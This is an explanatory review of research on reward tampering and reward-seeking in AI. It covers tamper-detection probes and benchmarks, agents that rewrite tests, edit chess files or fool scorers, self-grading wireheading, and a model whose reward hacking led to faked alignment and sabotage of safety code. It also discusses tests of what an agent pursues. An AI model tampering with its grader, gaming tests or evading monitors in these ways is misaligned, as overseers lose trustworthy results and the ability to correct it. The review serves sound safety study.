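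*Exclusion fine-tuning* retrains the model itself. The model still learns to predict each measurement from all the data, but it learns to predict "all positive" only from trusted examples and from untrusted examples with at least one negative measurement. This leaves out untrusted examples whose measurements are all positive, which include every fake. The exclusion is meant to make the model base its "all positive" prediction on whether the diamond is there rather than on signs of successful tampering.

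Roger and colleagues doubt that this explains the method's success on the vault data, where it had an AUROC of 0.89. The predictions of separate measurements were supposed to keep the signs of tampering apart, but when the researchers retrained only the "all positive" prediction, without the others, the AUROC was 0.90.

### Results on four datasets

The other datasets are less tidy. GPT-4 wrote the *generated stories*, in which an AI has to make a certain profit and an auditor checks the bank's website, phones the bank and looks at the transactions. In some stories, the AI plans to fool the auditor instead of making the profit. GPT-4 also judged what each check would find and whether the money would really be there.

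In *text properties*, the model reads a passage with a list of editing rules and has to tell whether the last rule applies. That rule would add joy, predictions and a reference to a film, but other rules can add similar things. In *function correctness*, a program may pass all its tests and still be wrong. For example, a function that should add x and y but returns 2x passes if the only tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

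| Dataset | Model | AUROC for predicting single measurements | AUROC for predicting "all positive" | Telling real from fake positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Codegen, 350 million parameters | 0.97 | 0.93 | Tamper-evidence probe 0.93, exclusion fine-tuning 0.89 |
| Generated stories | Pythia, 1.4 billion | 0.92 | 0.91 | Tamper-evidence probe best at 0.86, PACE somewhat worse, exclusion fine-tuning poor |
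| Text properties | MPT, 7 billion | 0.84 | 0.75 | Tamper-evidence probe clearly above the simple baselines |
| Function correctness | Codegen, 2 billion | 0.77 | 0.80 | Nothing better than the simple baselines |

The simple baselines either train only on the trusted set or use the measurement predictor's own confidence. On the stories, a probe trained only on the trusted set scored below 0.5, so it tended to rank fakes above real positives.

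The researchers also trained probes on the true outcomes to estimate the best possible result. On stories and text properties, no technique came close to that estimate. For the vault data, they write in the text that no technique came close, but in a summary table that four did. The AUROCs of about 0.9 are a better guide than either description.

The techniques did worst on the two datasets that lack traces of failed tampering. A program with an innocent mistake will often pass some tests and fail others, so disagreement between tests is weak evidence of tampering. Roger and colleagues could not tell whether the poor results came from the techniques or the datasets. The function-correctness model also predicted the tests poorly, and even a probe trained on the true outcomes did badly on that dataset.

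An AUROC doesn't provide a cut-off for separating real from fake. For the vault data, the researchers chose one by fitting two bell curves to the probe's scores, aiming to let through 5% of the fakes. The tamper-evidence probe let through 3.8%. It also did about as well on programs that used tampering methods left out of its training data.

These are baselines from 2023, on small models. A larger chatbot would solve some of the datasets if asked for the truth, and the researchers obtained the true outcomes for the stories this way. They used small fine-tuned models to imitate a harder situation, in which a model has information that no person has. A chatbot asked for the truth in that situation might answer with what people would believe.

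### When the probe learns what the overseer will notice

One variant of the stories produced a failure much like the human simulator. The researchers added to each story a passage stating whether the auditor's checks would agree and whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. The tamper-evidence probe stopped working, even though the passage should have made the task easier. Roger and colleagues conclude that such a probe may learn whether the overseer would find evidence of tampering, instead of whether any tampering took place. Some versions that trained the whole model from scratch to predict evidence of tampering reached 0.90 to 0.95.

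The probe also needs failed tampering attempts to learn from, and an agent that loses reward whenever measurements disagree will learn to produce few. People could supply examples themselves by tampering with some of the measurements, which is easier than fooling all of them. Signs of attempted tampering can also appear when an AI has successfully defended the sensors against someone else. Penalising those signs would discourage the AI from protecting the sensors.

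The programs and stories in these experiments were fixed in advance, and nothing was trying to get past the detector. In REALab, by contrast, the agent learned to avoid its tampering detector when trained against it.

### Two classifiers that learn to disagree

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, tried a method that doesn't need failed attempts. If the trusted data fit two concepts equally well, the method tries to learn both. ACE trains two classifiers side by side:

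1. Both learn to predict the labels in the trusted set.
2. For each untrusted example, ACE computes (1 − p₁) · p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two classifiers give to "the diamond is there". The result is high when the first classifier answers no and the second answers yes.
3. It takes the examples with the highest values and trains the classifiers to disagree about them more confidently.
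4. It repeats this as training goes on, so that small initial differences can grow into two distinct concepts.

The designers must at least specify how often the concepts disagree. For the tampering data, Daniels and colleagues set this rate to 10%, about the share of fakes in the untrusted set. Tampering only makes things look better than they are, so the first classifier should be the one that tracks the diamond.

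Averaged over eight runs, ACE came within 0.01 AUROC of the 2023 tamper-evidence probe on the vault data, without using any measurements from the untrusted set. On the stories, it did much better than the simple baselines but worse than the probe. The probe was still the best method on both datasets, with AUROCs of 0.985 on the vault data and 0.961 on the stories.

Daniels and colleagues quote 0.95 and 0.86 as the original results for the same probe. They suspect the difference comes from random starting values and the order of the training data, and they warn against comparing the two sets of figures directly. The rise is therefore poor evidence of progress, but it suggests that results on these benchmarks depend heavily on details of training.

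ACE can also fail if the two classifiers disagree based on an irrelevant feature. For instance, they might split the programs by length and still fit all the trusted labels.

### Is the truth there to be found?

All of these methods depend on the model representing the true outcome in some usable form. A predictor might have no variable that means "the diamond is in the vault", in which case a probe would have nothing to detect. De Blanc's agent faced a similar problem when its model of the world changed and its old goal no longer matched anything in the new model.

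Christiano and colleagues treat this mismatch as a central unsolved part of the problem. They point out that a reporter can work out the truth from the predictor's variables even if none of them represents it directly. For example, if the predictor records what is at each position in space, a reporter can go through the positions until it finds the diamond. But the less the predictor's concepts resemble human ones, the more complicated this translation may become. A human simulator doesn't get more complicated, since it only has to model a person, so training that favours simple reporters could select it.

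Roger and colleagues reply by choosing measurements that a model can hardly predict without tracking the outcome. To predict what a program will print, a model probably has to follow what happens to the list. They concede that no simple test can confirm this. In the function-correctness data, a model could also predict each test's result by looking only for errors in the lines of code that the test runs, without working out whether the whole function is correct.

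Their ceilings provide some indirect evidence. A probe trained on the true outcomes was almost perfect on the stories, so that model contained the information in a form that could be extracted with a weighted sum. A method without the true outcomes may not find it, though, and the same kind of probe did poorly on function correctness.

Another reply is that a detector may not need to find the truth. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the Alignment Research Center tries to distinguish when a predictor expects the diamond to stay in the vault from when it expects someone to fool the cameras. The group argues in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* that the predictor reaches the same prediction by different routes. It normally expects the sensors to agree because they all reflect the same world, but after tampering it expects them to agree because someone designed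 the false readings to be consistent. A detector could learn what the normal route looks like inside the model and flag anything else.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this approach on models with a hidden change in behaviour. They trained two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another group, such as Bob. They trained the detectors only on easy questions with names from Alice's group, then tested whether the detectors could pick out prompts with names from Bob's group among harder questions with names they hadn't seen.

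A typical detector measures how far the model's internal state x lies from the trusted average μ, allowing for the normal variation Σ:

√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

The best detector also used unlabelled test examples. Its average AUROC was 0.94 on Mistral but only 0.79 on Llama. Llama's averages on tasks other than arithmetic were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance. Most scores were as high or higher on an earlier version of the data with only two names, probably because the detectors were recognising the name.

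These models had no sensors to fool, and simple cues triggered the faulty behaviour, so the experiment is only a rough analogue of tampering. No detector worked on every model and task. Johnston and colleagues think such methods may be good enough when the stakes are low, since developers can tolerate some misses and improve the detector as they go. A system that could do serious harm with one action would need a detector that catches the first attempt.

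## Tampering by language-model agents

Language-model agents now write software by running commands and editing files, and the tests that grade their work are often files on the same computer. Whether such an agent can alter its reward function may depend only on a file permission. In studies from 2025 and 2026, the share of agents that exploit such opportunities ranges from below 1% to almost 100%.

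Much of that spread comes from differences in how the opportunity to tamper arose. Some researchers build a situation that invites tampering and count how often models tamper. Others reward a model for whatever raises its score and observe tampering emerge during training. Much less evidence comes from people who use agents for ordinary work.

Studies also differ in what they count. Editing the tests is tampering, but looking up the answer online or writing a program that handles only the cases in the tests is not. Many published figures combine these behaviors under "cheating" or "reward hacking", so they don't measure how often agents tamper.

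### Setups that invite it

Palisade Research, an AI safety group, told models to win a chess game against Stockfish, an engine they had no chance of beating fairly. The models could edit the file that stored the position, but nobody told them to cheat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) gives the figures from the August 2025 version of Palisade's paper. OpenAI's o3 hacked the environment in 88% of its runs and won no games fairly. The earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs. The figures show what these models do when hacking is the only way to succeed, but are much weaker evidence of how they behave on tasks they can do legitimately.

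Small changes in wording can also change the result. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told one of OpenAI's Astra models that the test measured "your ability" to beat the best chess algorithms. The model used a chess engine in all 20 attempts, winning 19 games and drawing one, and never disclosed it. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model could work out by its own reasoning, it used the engine in none of 5 attempts, and lost. Using an engine isn't tampering, since the recorded games really took place, and under the first wording it is debatable whether it was cheating, though hiding the engine is harder to excuse.

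Agents also copy each other's cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. The agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected it. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. Vaid counted any cheating meant to pass an automated check, so these figures may include little or no tampering.

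Researchers compare models using sets of tasks with loopholes. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gives agents programming problems in a folder where they can edit the test files or write code that only reproduces the expected answers. It detects hacking with extra tests hidden from the agent, a language model that judges the agent's work, and a check for changes to the test files. Only the last measures tampering specifically. The judge was very good at recognising clear cases, and the hidden tests added little.

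*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on longer tasks where they could skip a verification step, infer the answer from nearby information or tamper with the functions that evaluate them. The study linked reinforcement learning to higher rates of these exploits. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes whose use a program can detect, so no person or other model has to decide what counts as a hack. This makes the count more reliable, but only for the kinds of hack that were planted.

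### Gray Swan's cheating rates

The most recent comparison covers 20 models and comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of safety tests that the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

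| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The confidence intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so small differences in the ranking mean little. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance.

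These rates cover cheating in general. Faisal lists three kinds: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using, but it didn't tamper with a score. Neither Faisal nor Gray Swan's overview of the tracker gives the number of scenarios that involve tampering.

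The interpretation of the low rates depends heavily on how many scenarios gave the agent a chance to tamper. Suppose that only 5 of the 25 did, and that all of Fable 5.2's cheating took place in those five. Its average cheating rate there would be 4.1% × 25/5 = 20.5%. The same overall rate of 4.1% could also come entirely from other kinds of cheating, in which case its rate of tampering would be zero.

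A low rate on one test also doesn't always carry over to others. Gray Swan's rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 0.8%, while Hoang's was 20 out of 20, though Hoang may have used an earlier Astra model and counted something that Gray Swan didn't.

### Cheating that evaluators didn't plan for

Capability evaluations provide a different kind of evidence. They are designed to measure what a model can do, not to elicit tampering, but they still give the model a score to reach and often place it in a flawed environment.

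*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes models from several developers that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task's setup. On tasks that reward fast programs, for instance, a model could interfere with the timer instead of making the program faster. OpenAI's o3 reward hacked in about 30% of its runs on a set of research-engineering tasks where it could see the scoring code. On a larger set of software tasks, where it generally couldn't see that code, the rate was below 1%.

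When METR asked the models about such strategies, the models disavowed them, so they seem to have known that users wouldn't want them. Explaining the intended task more clearly may therefore not be enough to prevent tampering. METR's count could be too low, because tampering is harder to notice when the resulting score is good but not impossibly high.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation used an unsanctioned message board to work together on ways to fool or tamper with the automated scorer.

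In security evaluations, agents mostly cheat by finding the answer rather than altering the score. A typical task asks the agent to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) ran 22 models on 23 such tasks with three prompts, once per combination, and audited all 1,518 records. With the basic prompt, the models passed in 41.5% of runs, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so they solved the task legitimately in 26.1% of runs. They cheated by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the flag from files belonging to the evaluation.

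Telling the models not to cheat reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Eight models still produced passes by cheating, and four cheated more under some of the stricter prompts. The cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the evaluation's infrastructure, which is closer to tampering.

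An earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, found cheating in only 0.3% of its records for Cybench, a widely used set of security tasks. Kouremetis presents the new figure as the true extent of the problem, but the two audits covered different models and used different methods. NIST analysed records collected for other purposes. People checked every successful case of cheating that its software flagged, which guards against false alarms but not missed cases. NIST also has a separate category for "solution contamination", in which an agent gets information it wasn't meant to have, and this makes its results more useful to anyone interested in tampering.

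*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations. It warns that a model may appear to have an ability when it has only exploited the task. In that case, a high score is poor evidence of what the model can do, as well as of what it is trying to do.

### A model that sets its own reward

The studies so far tested finished models. Others follow a model during training, where tampering can earn reward and so become more common.

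The simplest setup hands the model its reward outright. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. They compared three conditions:

- In the *control* condition, the reward was an external score for the answer.
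- In the *honest* condition, the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the reward was still the external score.
- In the *self-grade* condition, the model's own grade was the reward.

Their theory predicts what the best policy will do in the last condition. Suppose that working honestly earns at most r per step, where r is less than 1, and that the model can always claim a grade of 1. With a discount factor γ, claiming 1 forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), the highest return possible. Working honestly for one step and then acting as well as possible is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least

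1/(1 − γ) − γ/(1 − γ) − r = 1 − r.

This is above zero for any discount factor, so even a completely short-sighted agent gains by inflating its grade.

The trained models showed the same pattern. On summaries, Llama's reward in the self-grade condition rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it reached about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and about 0.55 when it didn't, so control over the reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of that 0.92.

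Some of the remaining 0.55 may come from how summaries are scored rather than from overconfidence. ROUGE, the external score for summaries, measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary, and even good summaries rarely score close to 1. A model that gives a decent summary 0.7 might therefore be right by a reader's standards. On tasks with clearly right or wrong answers, inflation in the honest condition was close to zero or negative. For film reviews, inflation was about 0.20 when the grade set the reward.

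Mistral still got 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades, although only the grade earned any reward in this condition. Africa and Ting suggest that a capable model may treat the task and the inflated grade as two sources of reward. It seems more likely that Mistral could already do simple arithmetic and that training did not discourage correct answers.

The experiment strongly invited tampering. The models didn't have to find a flaw or break a rule, and one could argue that they used the reward channel exactly as the researchers built it. The result still matters to developers who train a model using its judgements of its own work, because ordinary training led the models to exploit the channel within 500 rounds.

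### Rewriting the tests during training

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, on programming problems of medium and high difficulty. An attempt earned 0.5 if the code compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The model saw the problem but not the tests. It could include a new version of the function that ran the tests, which would replace the original, but the prompt never mentioned this, so the model had to discover it for itself. Wu and Tang counted an attempt as hacking if it rewrote the test function, so nearly everything they measured is reward-function tampering in the strict sense.

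Both models went through the same three phases in each of five training runs:

1. For about the first 10 steps, many attempts rewrote the tests but gained nothing, because the new tests contained cases that the model's own code couldn't pass.
2. Until about step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success.
3. After that they went back to rewriting the tests, this time with versions that checked nothing, and the tampering soon dominated training.

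The models returned to tampering because honest attempts received so little reward. Their training method has the model make 16 attempts at each problem and strengthens attempts according to how many standard deviations they score above the group's average. If one attempt tampers successfully for a reward of 3.5 and the other 15 fail for 0.5 each, the tampering attempt is 3.9 standard deviations above the average. If eight of the others had solved the problem honestly, the tampering attempt would be only 0.9 above, and training would strengthen the honest solutions by the same amount.

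Wu and Tang tested this explanation in two ways. When the problems were easier, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to tampering, but Llama, which solved fewer, still did. They also limited how many correct solutions could influence each training step, and both models turned to tampering sooner when the limit was lower.

After training, they gave every model the chance to rewrite the tests on new problems and counted how often it did. They then took the chance away and measured how many problems it could solve:

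| Training | Phi-4-mini: tampered | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama: tampered | Llama: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could not rewrite tests | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| Could rewrite tests | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Same, with shortcut signal suppressed while writing | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Same, with a penalty from an AI judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Same, with a penalty from the shortcut signal | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

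The first two rows show that the tampering came from training. Models trained without access to the tests almost never rewrote them when they later could. The models trained with access were much worse at programming.

The shortcut signal comes from inside the model. Wu and Tang wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the speaker wanted to take an illegitimate shortcut, and averaged the difference between the model's internal states for the two. How far an attempt extends in that direction is its shortcut score. If the score is z standard deviations above the group's average, the best version of the penalty changes the reward r to

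r′ = r · (1 − α · σ(z)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Attempts with below-average scores keep their full reward. With α = 1, successful tampering still earns 3.5 × 0.27, or about 0.9, when z = 1, which is more than the 0.5 for an honest failure. With α = 2, it earns about −1.6. This probably explains why tampering by Phi-4-mini fell from 84.0% to 24.9% when Wu and Tang raised α from 1 to 2.

Training against an internal signal carries the risk that appeared in REALab, where an agent learned to evade the detector that penalised it. Wu and Tang checked that the shortcut direction hardly changed during training, but they describe this check only for models trained without the penalty, which were under no pressure to evade detection. They also point out that restricting access to the tests is simpler than any of these remedies. They allowed access deliberately, to have a form of hacking they could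 count unambiguously.

### What learning to hack led to

In 2024, Anthropic studied whether milder forms of gaming could lead to tampering. Its researchers trained a model on a series of increasingly serious loopholes, then gave it a chance to rewrite its own reward. The model did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, without having been trained to.

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported on a more realistic case. They chose programming environments used in the company's production training that they knew were vulnerable to hacks. They then taught a pretrained model about possible hacks, either through invented documents or through its prompt, and trained it on those environments. Some of the hacks made the tests pass whatever the code did, and the model learned to use them. This preparation made hacking more likely, so the experiment doesn't show how often hacking arises in normal production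 training.

The researchers considered hacking to have started once successful hacks appeared in more than 2% of the episodes in a training step. From about then, the model that had learned from documents became more misaligned on all six of their evaluations, while a comparison model, trained on the same environments with hacking discouraged, did not. When the researchers asked the hacking model simple questions about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about pretending to be aligned. When they asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. It also cooperated with people who had harmful aims. Its training had not directly rewarded any of these behaviors.

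Three remedies worked, including preventing the hacking, for example by penalising it during training, and making safety training more varied. Standard safety training, which used chat-style conversations, made the model behave well in similar conversations but not when it worked as an agent.

The third and more surprising remedy was inoculation prompting, in which the researchers told the model during training that hacking was acceptable in these environments. The model still hacked in more than 99% of episodes, but its misalignment elsewhere fell by 75–90%, probably because it no longer learned to associate hacking with being the kind of system that does forbidden things. Since this remedy doesn't stop the tampering itself, the model's test results on those tasks are still worthless to the developer.

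In August 2026, Anthropic researchers described a larger experiment in which they trained a model about the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulated tests, the model was willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it attacked outside systems to get an answer key. It had never made such attacks before this training. It behaved well in tests without a clear grader, and the next section discusses what this suggests about whether it was pursuing reward.

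Developers don't intentionally reward hacking in their real training runs, but they may not find every flaw in time. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents in 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had no warning of misalignment this severe from its pre-release audits, and that reducing reward hacking in training becomes harder as models advance. The company is fixing or removing environments that encourage reward hacking.

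### Reports from ordinary use

Outside laboratories and evaluations, the best available figures come from complaints. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects public posts about misbehaving AI agents, and uses a language model to sort them into categories. The published set contains 3,607 incidents from GitHub, Hacker News and LessWrong, and one incident can belong to several categories:

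| Category | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overeagerness | 1,566 | 43.4% |
| Destructive actions | 622 | 17.2% |
| Reward hacking | 217 | 6.0% |
| Metric spoofing | 87 | 2.4% |
| Test tampering | 45 | 1.2% |

These reports suggest that agents sometimes tamper with tests outside experiments designed to elicit it, although nobody has verified the individual cases. The 1.2% is a share of complaints and can't be used to estimate the share of tasks on which agents tamper, because most people whose agent did its job don't post about it. The comparison between categories is also unreliable, because users will notice immediately if an agent deletes a week of work but are less likely to notice a weakened test, since all the tests pass.

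## Testing whether an agent pursues the signal or the outcome

Suppose one agent wants an apricot on the plate and another wants the reward button pressed. They behave the same way as long as the observer presses the button exactly when an apricot is on the plate. The table compares them in four situations. The observed reward is 1 if someone presses the button and 0 otherwise.

| Situation | Agent seeking apricots | Its reward | Agent seeking reward | Its reward |
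|---|---|---|---|---|
| The observer rewards only real apricots | Fetches an apricot | 1 | Fetches an apricot | 1 |
| A wax apricot is nearby and fools the observer | Fetches a real apricot | 1 | Uses the wax one | 1 |
| The observer now rewards plums instead | Fetches an apricot | 0 | Fetches a plum | 1 |
| Nobody is at the button | Fetches an apricot | 0 | Could do anything | 0 |

When the observer is reliable, no amount of data can distinguish the two agents. With the wax apricot, they behave differently but get the same score, so someone would have to inspect the plate to tell them apart. Their scores differ only when the observer rewards plums, and then the agent that does what the designers wanted scores lower.

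When a model learns the wrong lesson from training, developers usually add examples where the right and wrong lessons lead to different behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) points out that this may fail against reward-seeking. A model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward also does well on the new examples, so training doesn't penalise it.

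### Inferring goals from actions

An agent's actions can reveal more than its score, provided that different goals would lead to different actions. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, describe how an observer can work backwards from actions to goals. In their model, a goal is a fact about the environment state, such as "the agent has the blue gem". The observer starts with a probability P(g) for each possible goal g. At each step the agent follows its current plan, and it makes a new plan when the old one runs out or something unexpected happens. After observations o₁ to oₜ, the probability of a goal is

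P(g | o₁, …, oₜ) ∝ P(g) · Σ ∏ₖ P(oₖ₊₁ | sₖ₊₁) · P(sₖ₊₁ | sₖ, aₖ) · P(aₖ | sₖ, pₖ) · P(pₖ | sₖ, pₖ₋₁, g).

The sum runs over every sequence of states s, plans p and actions a that could have produced the observations. Apart from the prior, the goal appears only in the last factor, which describes the plans that an agent with that goal would make. The sum is too large to compute, so the method keeps a limited set of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. As new observations arrive, it extends the plans and gives more weight to the guesses that fit them.

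A single update is easy to do by hand. Suppose a robot stands in a corridor with a fruit bowl at one end and an unguarded reward button at the other. The observer thinks it equally likely that the robot wants an apricot on the plate or wants the button down. A robot that wants the apricot would step towards the bowl with probability 0.9, and one that wants the button down would do so with probability 0.2. The robot steps towards the bowl, so

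P(apricot | step) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45/0.55 ≈ 82%.

Another equally informative step raises this to 95%. If the button were behind a locked door, both robots would have to fetch an apricot, and the observer's belief would stay at 50%.

The method also allows for agents that plan badly. Each search for a plan stops after exploring a limited number of states, and the limit varies at random. In one example, an agent spends its first key on a door that brings it closer to a blue gem, without realising that it needed to collect two other keys first. The agent never gets the gem, but the method still infers that the gem was its goal.

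The robot's step toward the fruit bowl is weaker evidence of its goal if the robot might plan poorly. A robot that wants the button down may not have noticed that the button is unguarded, and then it would also head for the bowl. If the observer therefore raises the probability that a robot with the button goal takes this step from 0.2 to 0.7, seeing the step makes the apricot goal only 56% likely.

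An observer using this method can only find goals on the list. If "the button is down" isn't on it, the observer will explain everything the robot does in terms of fruit. The observer also needs a reasonably accurate view of the state. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model mistaken observations as random errors in individual facts, but an agent that stages a scene produces errors that all support the same false story.

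### Behaviour fits many goals

The observer had to assume how well the robot plans, and behaviour alone can't confirm that assumption. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that any behaviour fits many combinations of a goal and a way of planning. If the robot always walks to the fruit bowl and puts an apricot on the plate, each of these descriptions predicts its behaviour perfectly:

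| What the robot wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| An apricot on the plate | Always chooses the best action |
| No apricot on the plate | Always chooses the worst action |
| The button down | Plans well, but doesn't know that it can reach the button |
| Nothing | Fetches apricots whatever the result |

Let a planner p be a rule that turns a reward function R into a policy, π = p(R). Define a contrary planner by p′(R) = p(−R). Then

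p′(−R) = p(R) = π,

so a contrary planner with the opposite goal does exactly the same thing in every situation. Choosing the simplest description doesn't solve the problem. Reversing both the goal and the planner makes a description only slightly longer, and a description with no goal at all may be shorter than the correct one.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, reach a similar conclusion for an observer who knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. The observer attributes a goal and a belief about the environment to the system. The attribution is acceptable if the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of reaching the goal, assuming the belief is true. They prove that every system has at least one acceptable attribution, and in general many. Some are trivial. For example, any behaviour is optimal if the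 system supposedly believes that it will succeed whatever it does.

As with corrupted rewards, the observer needs information from another source. An observer who knows what the robot believes, and can assume that it is reasonably competent, can rule out most of these descriptions. A good test of an agent's goals therefore has to control what the agent believes.

### Changing what actions do

Researchers can also change the effects of an agent's actions and see whether the agent adapts. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

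Suppose an agent has two levers. The left one puts an apricot on the plate, and the observer then presses the button. If researchers rewire the levers so that the right one delivers the apricot, an agent that wants apricots will switch levers, but so will an agent that wants the button pressed. To tell the two agents apart, the researchers have to stop apricots from leading to button presses and then rewire the levers again. An agent that wants apricots for their own sake will switch levers again, but one that wanted them only for the reward has no reason to.

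What the test shows depends on how the agent learns about the change. If the researchers retrain the agent after each rewiring, its new behaviour shows what the training process selects for. To learn what the *trained* agent pursues, they have to test it without retraining it and make sure it knows what the levers now do. Otherwise, it may keep pulling the old lever only because it doesn't know that anything has changed.

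*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no test with a scale. The measure is how much better an observer can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal, more or less reliably, than by guessing at random. If the agent pulls the apricot lever 90% of the time, the improvement is

1 + 0.9 · log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 · log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53 bits per choice,

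out of a possible 1. While apricots always lead to button presses, the goal of pressing the button gets the same 0.53. If the researchers put apricots and button presses on different levers and the agent continues to choose apricots, assuming that it wants to press the button no longer helps to predict what it does.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

For a language model, the equivalent of rewiring the levers is to change what it believes will earn reward from the grader, the program or model that scores its work. The easiest way is through the prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the user asked for an odd number, but what looked like stray data in the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even ones. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training answered 4.

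Prompts are unreliable, though, because a capable model may suspect a test. In one case, a model reasoned that it should side with the user because graders would reward that. The test would have counted the model as loyal to the user, even though it was trying to please the grader.

Højmark and colleagues therefore instilled the beliefs by training the model on invented documents, such as news articles, academic papers and company memos. The documents described what the grader and another party preferred, but not how AI models responded, so the model had no behaviour to imitate. The procedure was:

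1. Train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers one way of writing code and the other party prefers the opposite.
2. Train a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same tasks and count how often each uses a particular style f.

If G is the grader, D the other party and R the rate at which a copy uses style f, the result is

gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f).

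A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The styles were choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. The other parties were the model's users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU law.

The researchers set two parties against each other because an earlier version with only one party had failed. They had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that EU law favoured a certain style. The model concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style for that reason. Similarly, a model that learns only about the grader's preference may assume that users share it.

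### What the o3 checkpoints did

The main experiment used four checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of its training. They came from a reinforcement learning run that OpenAI had used to make o3 more capable, before any safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding styles, six pairs of parties and two directions. They tested these copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

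Averaged over all tasks, the models sided with the grader more strongly as training went on. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the later models had not simply become more responsive to any authority mentioned in the documents. The shift toward the grader was clear on short programming problems and on a task that tested whether the model kept a promise, but it was smaller and less certain on two other sets of tasks.

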